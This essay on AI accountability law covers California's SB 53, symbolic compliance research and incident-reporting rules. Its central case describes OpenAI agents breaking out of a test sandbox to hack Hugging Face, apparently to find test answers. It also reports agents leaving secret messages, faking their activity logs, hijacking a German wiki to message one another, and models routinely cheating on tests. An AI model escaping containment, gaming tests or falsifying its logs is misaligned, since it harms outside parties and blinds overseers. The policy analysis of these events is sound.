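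Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in November 2026. Their case will be harder than Bonta's, because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property as a result of the conduct.

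### Why the state used general law

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, but neither of California's two claims depends on an incident being reportable. The suit therefore shows that a state can use general law to at least take a developer to court over conduct that a specialised statute missed. Broad wording is useful because it can cover problems that legislators did not foresee.

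Bonta's use of general law doesn't show that he thought SB 53 was useless, or that general law is enough. SB 53 mainly offers civil penalties, so a state that wants a judge to change a company's practices has reason to use other laws. Bonta has also asked for more specialised law. In September 2026, he and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general urged Congress to immediately regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Attorney General's Office.

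General law is also open to the complaints that critics made about SB 1047. Bonta summarised the law as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place". An engineer could not tell from this which safeguards are proper, just as she could not from a statute requiring "reasonable care". Attorneys general also choose whom to sue, and OpenAI has complained of being singled out. A developer could face 50 attorneys general, each enforcing a different consumer law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records on the attack, and that the FTC is investigating the whole industry.

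### What courts can and cannot find out

Courts usually act slowly and after the harm has occurred. In *People v. ConAgra*, California local governments used nuisance law against manufacturers of lead paint. The litigation began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019, decades after most of the paint was applied. An attorney general can ask for an order sooner, and Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, before anything worse had happened. But if OpenAI contests the case, it could release several generations of models before a trial.

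Causation is another obstacle, since a company is liable only for harm it caused. Plaintiffs should be able to prove causation in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried out the attack. Proving it is much harder when a person acts on what a model tells them. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A court may have to decide whether a report would have prevented the attack. In a case about a biological weapon, it might have to decide whether the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library.

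Judges also have no technical staff to answer such questions. They can appoint a neutral expert, but they rely heavily on expert witnesses paid by the two sides, and the developer can usually afford more of them. If California wins, a judge may have to decide how secure a test environment must be and then check for years whether OpenAI keeps it that secure. An agency with engineers would be better suited to that job.

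Courts and attorneys general are much better at getting evidence. An incident report under SB 53 needs only a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demanded all of OpenAI's documents on the July attack and the testing that led to it. It also demanded records of any other unauthorised intrusion by the company's models, and the identity of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, along with the related documents. The state used its ordinary consumer protection law and didn't have to sue first. OpenAI had to identify any document it withheld as privileged and justify withholding it.

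No frontier AI law in California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to disclose anything like this. A subpoena's usefulness depends on the response, however, and California's complaint alleges that the state's subpoena produced very little. Once a lawsuit is under way, a judge can order a company to comply. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thought discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI, though that depends on the case not settling first.

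Demands for evidence can also deter people from raising concerns. Employees may be less willing to put a warning in writing if they expect a subpoena to reveal their names. Companies can also subpoena their critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed groups that had criticised it, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that one subpoena went to Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had helped draft SB 53. Calvin said it demanded his communications about the bill with California lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, and he called this intimidation. OpenAI denied it and said it was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors.

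## Does more paperwork produce box-ticking?

A subpoena can only obtain records that exist, and SB 53 and similar laws make developers create many, including safety frameworks, model reports and summaries of internal use. Critics of heavy regulation expect that a company with enough of these duties will treat them all as forms to fill in. Scholars call the result symbolic compliance, meaning that the company adopts the required documents and offices but otherwise carries on as before. This could weaken accountability even if nobody lied, because a regulator who receives a thick, well-organised file may see no reason to ask for more.

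Most of the evidence comes from employment and privacy law. Research on AI companies is newer and thinner, and hardly any of it concerns frontier developers.

### Anti-discrimination policies in court

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied why so much workplace inequality persisted in the United States fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) summarises her explanation. Title VII of the act forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, but it doesn't define discrimination or say how to prevent it, so personnel managers and company lawyers had to decide what the law meant in practice. They came to see their job as reducing the risk of lawsuits. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and appointed diversity officers, and other companies copied them. Employees took their complaints to these internal offices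 instead of to court. Eventually judges began to treat the existence of such procedures as evidence that an employer was obeying the law, even where they did little. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students coded how judges treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. They recorded "deference" when a judge used one of these as evidence of non-discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked. Deference rose in the district courts from 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999, and in the appeals courts from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

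A New York case, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, shows how much courts could defer to employers. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's complaint procedure required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the first problem but still ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

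*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to study who won. For each policy or procedure that a judge accepted without examining it, the employee's odds of winning even part of the case were about two-thirds lower, after controlling for the judge's politics and the type of case. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge examined the procedure and found it adequate.

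The study could not establish that deference caused these defeats, since a judge might have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation, because the association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The study is good evidence about how judges reason, but it did not measure how many of the winning employers had discriminated, so it is weaker evidence about how much misconduct the policies concealed.

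Edelman's work also supports the complaint about paperwork less than people sometimes suppose. No federal employment discrimination statute expressly required these policies and offices. Employers created them because the law was vague and they wanted something to show a court. The work is therefore a warning about unclear duties and judges who don't look closely, and it would apply even to a frontier developer that published a safety framework voluntarily. A judge in a negligence suit might accept the framework as proof of reasonable care without asking whether its tests could have detected the danger.

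Some of the structures did work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book on the subject, examines when symbolic structures might be effective. Earlier research that Krieger and colleagues cite suggests part of an answer. Agreements with a federal agency that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. The agreements required employers to reach a figure that an official could check, rather than only to show that a training course had taken place.

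### Privacy offices

Ari Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, found the same pattern in technology companies. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software, and watched demonstrations of their products. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "privacy by design", which even official guidance doesn't clearly define. It also requires "unambiguous" consent for collecting ordinary personal data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data, but doesn't explain what makes consent explicit, so companies had to work out the difference for themselves. Many of their privacy staff thought the law was more about risks to the company, such as fines and lawsuits, than about risks to users.

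Unlike Title VII, the GDPR requires specific paperwork, including records of data processing and, for risky uses, impact assessments, so Waldman says more about form-filling than Edelman did. He argues that vague aims and procedural duties make each other worse. A company can define a vague aim narrowly, then use the required paperwork to show that it has met its own definition. Software can produce much of that paperwork automatically. Enforcement was also too rare to correct these narrow definitions quickly, with the FTC averaging about ten privacy cases a year.

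Waldman's 2021 book *Industry Unbound* draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. The staff he met were often sincere, but according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he found that companies limited the influence of employees who cared about privacy and turned their work towards collecting more data. Similarly, an AI developer's safety team could write an honest risk assessment that has no effect on what the company releases.

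Other specialists view privacy regulation more favourably. Daniel Solove, a scholar of privacy law, wrote on TeachPrivacy that he considers many privacy laws and company privacy programmes "generally a good thing", although he thinks Waldman's criticisms deserve an answer. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had earlier interviewed nine prominent American privacy officers, who said that the FTC's broad and unpredictable powers helped them get senior management's attention. On that account, vague law strengthened the people inside companies who wanted to do more to protect privacy.

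The researchers disagree partly because they talked to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, while Waldman also spoke to engineers and vendors further from the top. None of them could observe how the same companies would have treated personal data without the paperwork, so they can't establish whether it made the companies more or less careful.

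### What people who build AI report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of how companies handle problems such as bias, privacy and safety in their AI systems. It gives the critics some support. Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was turning into "check-the-box" exercises, and that they were documenting systems for compliance rather than to understand them. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

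However, the practitioners mostly blamed a lack of time, staff and money. More than 120 of the 161 papers mentioned that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. A team with two weeks to assess a model will probably produce a superficial assessment, whether or not the law requires one. Extra paperwork can make this worse if the team stays the same size, which is the situation critics have in mind.

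But regulation can also enlarge responsible AI teams. Staff in several studies used existing or expected laws to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work, and some companies created new roles and review procedures before any law took effect. Deng and colleagues warn that these roles can also become symbolic if they don't influence what the company releases. The same law can therefore add both paperwork and staff to do it properly, and the balance probably differs from company to company.

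These findings rest almost entirely on what practitioners said about their own work. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 participants, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Most of the research also predates the widespread use of generative AI or ignores it, so the synthesis is suggestive at best for frontier developers. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study, because their speed and the stakes of their work may create different problems.

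A much smaller study, *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), looked directly at how developers regard legal duties. It reports on a 90-minute workshop held in November 2025 at a start-up that makes AI tools for training industrial workers. Eight employees (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) discussed 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act, proposed ways to meet each one, and charted the proposals by effort and impact.

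Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management all fell in the chart's high-effort, low-impact corner, labelled the "Money Pit". The developers called the value of documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They thought the formal risk process served auditors and had little to do with how they found problems in practice, which was by debugging and reviewing code. They were far more positive about logging what the AI system did. They had already wanted logs because customers often described errors incompletely, and one tool could serve both debugging and compliance. Telling users that they were dealing with an AI system was also easy, because the product already did so.

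The study is a weak basis for general claims. It covers one company with about ten people in development and related roles. The company's products were not in the act's high-risk category, so it was preparing for duties that mostly did not yet apply to it. Its AI governance officer, Simon Jarvers, ran the workshop and is the paper's first author, although an outside facilitator also took notes. Some of the trouble arose because the EU had still not published the simplified documentation template it had promised to small companies, a problem that better administration could fix.

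The ratings also measure usefulness to the developers, not to a forum in Bovens's sense. A company's accountant might well rate the annual external audit as high effort and low impact, because the audit is meant for people who don't already know what is in the books. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept this and do not call the verification duties unnecessary, since outsiders who oversee a self-interested company need evidence. The danger is that developers who see no point in a document will write it badly, and the people who need it will learn little from it.

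Several of the eight participants viewed the rules more favourably once they saw overlaps with their own aims. But seven still agreed afterwards that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources.

For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they recruited through their own contacts. None was a machine-learning engineer. Eleven complained that companies relied too heavily on good faith and assumptions when judging compliance. Two described financial pressure on auditors to sign off, and five doubted that fines were high or effective enough. The interviewees worried more that nobody tested the documents than that there were too many.

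### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an unusually clear case of an AI rule that produced few useful documents. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to notify job applicants. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people from that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. US employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

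In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

Those figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts if, for example, the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and they need not tell anyone if they conclude that the tools fall outside it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no covered tool, a condition Wright and colleagues named "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios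 above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also easily avoid publishing them.

A regulator could have investigated what the students could not. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so few can complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about the law to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

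Heavy paperwork cannot explain these results, because the law requires little more of an employer than one audit a year and a notice. Employers could exempt themselves without telling anyone, and the department barely checked. Frontier laws are less exposed to the first problem because their computing and revenue thresholds leave a large developer little room to claim that it isn't covered, and New York and Illinois will require such companies to register. The second problem could easily recur if agencies do not examine the reports they receive.

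### What release delays measure

Developers often measure the burden of regulation by how long it keeps products off the market. The British research organisation GovAI tried to count these delays in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026. The paper covered 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK.

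GovAI tentatively identified regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets. Most of those 56 involved data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. GovAI had to judge the most likely reason for each delay from public sources, which is difficult when a company has an interest in blaming regulators.

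The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. That result is limited evidence of how the act works under enforcement, because its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. The researchers also found no case in the first five months of 2026 in which a company delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, told Euronews that policymakers should still consider the risk that regulation delays access to the latest models.

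The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the text of the rules can't account for most of the difference between the two markets. GovAI attributes it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applied to language models. This fits the view that uncertainty burdens companies at least as much as the number of duties does. In one respect, the delays affected users fairly little. UK users never had to wait for the highest-ranked model, and EU users waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could already build applications with it.

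None of this shows whether the companies became more or less accountable, because a company can delay a product whether or not anyone has questioned it. Meta, which had the highest rate of delays in the study, provides examples of both. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. It changed its conduct before going ahead in 2025, giving users clearer notices and an easier way to object. In July 2024 Meta also said that it would withhold a new model from the EU because its regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Europeans lost access to that model, and no regulator learned anything about its safety.

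A rule that delays nothing could likewise be either excellent or useless. Local Law 144 probably delayed very few hiring decisions.

### Documents worth reading

Two documents of the same length can differ greatly in how much they help a forum. Suppose the imaginary developer from the start of this account writes down, before testing a model, that it will hold the model back if volunteers without training in biology can use it to complete more than half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. It then records how each volunteer did, who decided to release the model, and the reasons they gave. An official, or the outside biologist if she were allowed to see the document, could compare the results with the limit and ask about any discrepancy. If the developer instead writes that it "conducted rigorous testing and found the risk acceptable", the official and the biologist have neither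 a limit nor results to compare.

The first document is useful because the company's own account could have shown that it failed. The same was true of the hiring agreements with goals and timetables, and it would be true of an impact ratio if the law attached some consequence to a bad one. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that AI rules require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, which would give a regulator more information than a rigid template. An assessment is also unlikely to change anything if engineers finish it after managers have fixed the release date.

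SB 53 makes large developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lets them choose vague ones. Even a good document has to be read by someone competent to assess it. The judges in Edelman's sample often didn't examine the employers' policies in front of them, and New York City's officials missed most of what the state auditors found in the same companies.

The amount of paperwork still matters somewhat. Few people can design a good test for a model's ability to deceive or to help make a weapon, and duplicate reports could take up time these specialists would otherwise spend on testing. That is a reason to give developers a common form, but not a reason to stop asking for the facts.

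### A study of frontier developers

Nobody has yet measured whether more paperwork produces box-ticking at frontier developers, and it would be hard to do with the usual methods. There are too few developers for an ordinary statistical comparison. The same developers fall under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so researchers can't use one state as a control for another.

Each company makes many separate decisions, though, so researchers with access to internal records could compare samples of model releases and internal deployments from before and after January 2026, when SB 53's duties began. For each one, they could check whether staff finished the risk assessment before managers made the decision, whether the assessment led anyone to change the model, its safeguards or its release date, and whether the published summary matched the raw results. They could also count the hours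 safety specialists spent on testing and on writing. If hours had moved from testing to writing while the decisions stayed the same, the critics would have good evidence for their claim. Their claim would look much weaker if assessments had begun to change decisions more often. Models have also become more dangerous since the start of 2026, which might have made companies more careful without any law, so the researchers would need to compare decisions about models with similar capabilities.

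New York's new office could run a cleaner test by choosing at random some of the internal-use summaries it receives, asking the developers detailed questions about them, and checking whether their next summaries were fuller and more accurate than those of developers it had not questioned. This would test whether questioning leads developers to write real explanations rather than just fill in a form, which matters more for accountability than the number of pages. With only a handful of companies, the office would need several years of summaries to get a clear answer, and developers that heard about the questions might improve their own summaries before being asked.

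## Which incidents must be reported?

New York's office will be able to question developers about their risk assessments, but an assessment might not mention an accident nobody expected. California, New York and Illinois therefore separately require developers to report critical safety incidents. A law's definition of that term can determine whether anyone outside the company hears about an accident. California's definition had its first serious test in July 2026, six months after SB 53's duties began.

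### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it kept the models in a closed test environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the environment or attack another company.

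KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI had disclosed on July 20 that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On July 23 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it about the attack, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

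In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a report on the attack. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the groups found that about 700 agents had taken part, and that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, but it restricted the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

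The public might have learned much less if Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in. Companies do sometimes volunteer such information. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, though the subject was already in the news. A reporting law matters most for incidents that no outsider has noticed.

### Four categories of incident

The three states define a critical safety incident identically. It is any of the following:

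- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

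Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked whether the attack met this definition within days of OpenAI's announcement. The attack does not fit the first three categories, which require actual harm, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the fourth category, which has several conditions that an incident must all meet.

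Arnold and Llerena thought the models had arguably used deception, but that they might simply have tried every available way to solve the task. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The later finding about faked logs makes it much easier to argue that the models used deception.

Arnold and Llerena also thought the attack probably fell outside the exception for evaluations, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive the company. KQED read the exception more broadly and reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, since the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deception.

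The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The attack did limited financial damage, and much more would have to happen before it led to 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control as two of the three ways a catastrophe could begin, and OpenAI's models had done both. The law doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from, so a developer could argue that an attack only confirmed abilities it already knew its model had.

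California's officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for an incident like the theft of a customer list, but here the company's own models had attacked someone else. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may have relied on an incomplete account.

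Arnold and Llerena complain more broadly that the definition makes reporting depend on facts that the reports should help establish. Officials collect incident reports partly to find out whether a model deceived its developer and whether the risk has grown. Under SB 53, a developer has to report this kind of incident only if both are true, and the developer is the first to judge whether they are.

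Hugging Face could itself have written to the state, because SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets members of the public report incidents. But the agency isn't required to review those reports, only the ones developers send.

### How legislators narrowed the definition

An earlier version of SB 53 defined reportable incidents much more broadly. In the July 8, 2025 version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, any unauthorised access to model weights counted, even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control counted if it caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property". Deceptive techniques counted even without evidence that they had increased catastrophic risk.

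By September, legislators had removed property damage from the loss-of-control category, added a requirement of death or injury to the model-weights category, and added the condition about increased risk to the deception category. The committee's analysis of the final text lists the narrower incident categories among changes made to address opponents' concerns. It also says the reporting system should help identify potential harms before they become catastrophes. Three of the four categories, however, apply only after someone has suffered harm, which is hard to reconcile with that aim.

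The July text would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had to spend money investigating and repairing the breach, though lawyers could argue over whether that counts as damage to property rights. The evidence of faked logs might have been enough by itself to require a report under the old wording on deception.

Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack too. The incidents listed in its final text included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and both fit the attack well. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53.

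The narrower definition also affects employees, because SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the September 2025 changes excluded most AI company employees from protection and limited which safety problems employees could report with legal protection. An engineer who learned of an escape like the one in July might therefore hesitate to report it to the state.

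### The European duty

The EU's AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include serious harm to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice gives OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

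Lawyers disagree about whether this duty applied to the Hugging Face attack. The act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The German think tank cep argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the gap may lie in the act's design, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the attack, though developers might not have to report future ones.

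OpenAI notified the Commission anyway. This is weak evidence that a broad duty can produce information even when its limits are unclear, particularly as the Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers. The evidence is weak because OpenAI had already told the public, so it risked little more by notifying the Commission.

Two other incidents give a more mixed picture. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 and later filed a report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. Nobody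 had demonstrated any measurable harm, and the Code sets no clear deadline for reporting a model's misbehavior when it causes no harm.

The other incident involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv noted that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

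The AI Office can follow up on incidents by requesting information from companies, and California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53. In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

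### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, keeps California's four categories but removes the harm condition from two of them. Unauthorised access to model weights and "loss of control" of a model would count in every case. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. The bill sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and treats each day a violation continues as a separate violation, so a developer that hid an incident for a month could owe $30 million.

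OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this bill. Companies are asked whether an incident involved their internal use of a model, which suggests the drafters had unreleased models in mind. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company might claim it never lost control of a model it could still switch off.

The table applies each text to the attack.

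| Text | Is harm necessary? | Main point in dispute | Was the attack reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted, with the New York and Illinois acts | In three of four categories | Whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | No, according to California officials |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Not for access to weights or deception | Whether Hugging Face's costs counted as property damage | Probably |
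| EU AI Act | Yes, but of more kinds | Whether the act covers unreleased models | Disputed; OpenAI notified the Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Not for access to weights or loss of control | What "loss of control" means | Almost certainly |

California does not appear to have changed its definition of an incident since the attack. OpenAI asked for a wider law in August, but by then the legislature was in the last days of its session. The two bills Newsom signed in September concern audits and auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Newsom's office has told critics that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. However, the law's annual review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of an incident.

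Lowering the threshold for reporting would not by itself have told California much, because the short report SB 53 requires would have contained less information than OpenAI published voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether anything similar had happened before, and what would have to change before testing resumed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, also concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

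### Too many reports

A wider definition could produce more reports than officials can use, because models often misbehave in tests. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and in one case a model that was supposed to update an app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such attempt counted as deception or loss of control, a developer that runs thousands of tests could have to send the government hundreds of reports, nearly all of them trivial.

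The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties could encourage developers to report too many incidents. Banks already face a similar incentive. US financial institutions must report transactions they suspect involve crime, and they filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts called the problem "crying wolf" in a 2011 paper. If a bank faces heavy fines for missing a suspicious payment and no penalty for reporting an innocent one, it will report almost everything, and investigators will learn little from any single report.

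However, there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of banks. California's complaint against OpenAI mentions more than 80 losses of control during testing. A small office could read 80 short reports in a week or two, and would probably notice patterns that it couldn't see in a single report. The number of reports is therefore a good reason not to require one for every attempt to cheat on a test, but it doesn't justify exempting cases where a model reaches systems outside the company. A law could also let a developer cover related events in one report, so that an attack by 700 agents doesn't require 700 reports.

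### Reasons not to look

A more serious worry is that developers might avoid looking for problems they would have to report. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell modelled this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) and found that a duty to disclose makes better use of the information companies already have, but that companies gather more information when they can keep bad news to themselves.

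Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious flaw. A clean result would bring in $5 million of extra business, while publicity about a flaw would cost $50 million. If the developer can keep a bad result secret, it can expect to gain $3 million (an 80% chance of $5 million, minus the $1 million cost). If it must disclose the result, it can expect to lose $7 million (the same $3 million, minus a 20% chance of losing $50 million), so it does better not to test. The example leaves out the value of finding a flaw early enough to fix it, which could be enormous for a dangerous model. It also assumes nobody will ask why the developer didn't run the test.

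SB 53 gives developers some reason to look less carefully for problems. It requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments, but doesn't specify how many assessments they must carry out or how thorough these must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that this rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously. A company's safety framework may promise some assessments, but the company writes the framework. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident also starts only when the developer discovers it, so a company that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to report.

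Reporting can also expose a company to legal action. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the figure of more than 80 incidents came from the company itself. The lawsuit may well be justified, but other developers will have noticed that OpenAI's disclosures helped the state to sue, while companies that said nothing attracted less attention. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it can still investigate what a report describes.

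A better remedy for this problem is to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. A law could set minimum standards for monitoring AI agents during tests, and penalise a developer that missed an incident because it had ignored those standards. Narrowing the definition of a reportable incident would help little, because a developer that wants to avoid finding incidents can do so under any definition.

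### How aviation gets people to report

Aviation has dealt with the same two problems for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance from air traffic control allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

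The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before publishing anything. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. Experienced pilots and controllers screen them all and choose some for closer study, so a large number of minor reports doesn't overwhelm it.

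People who report get limited protection. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish them, but it may use evidence from other sources. If they broke a rule unintentionally and sent the report within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence. They lose this waiver of penalties if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

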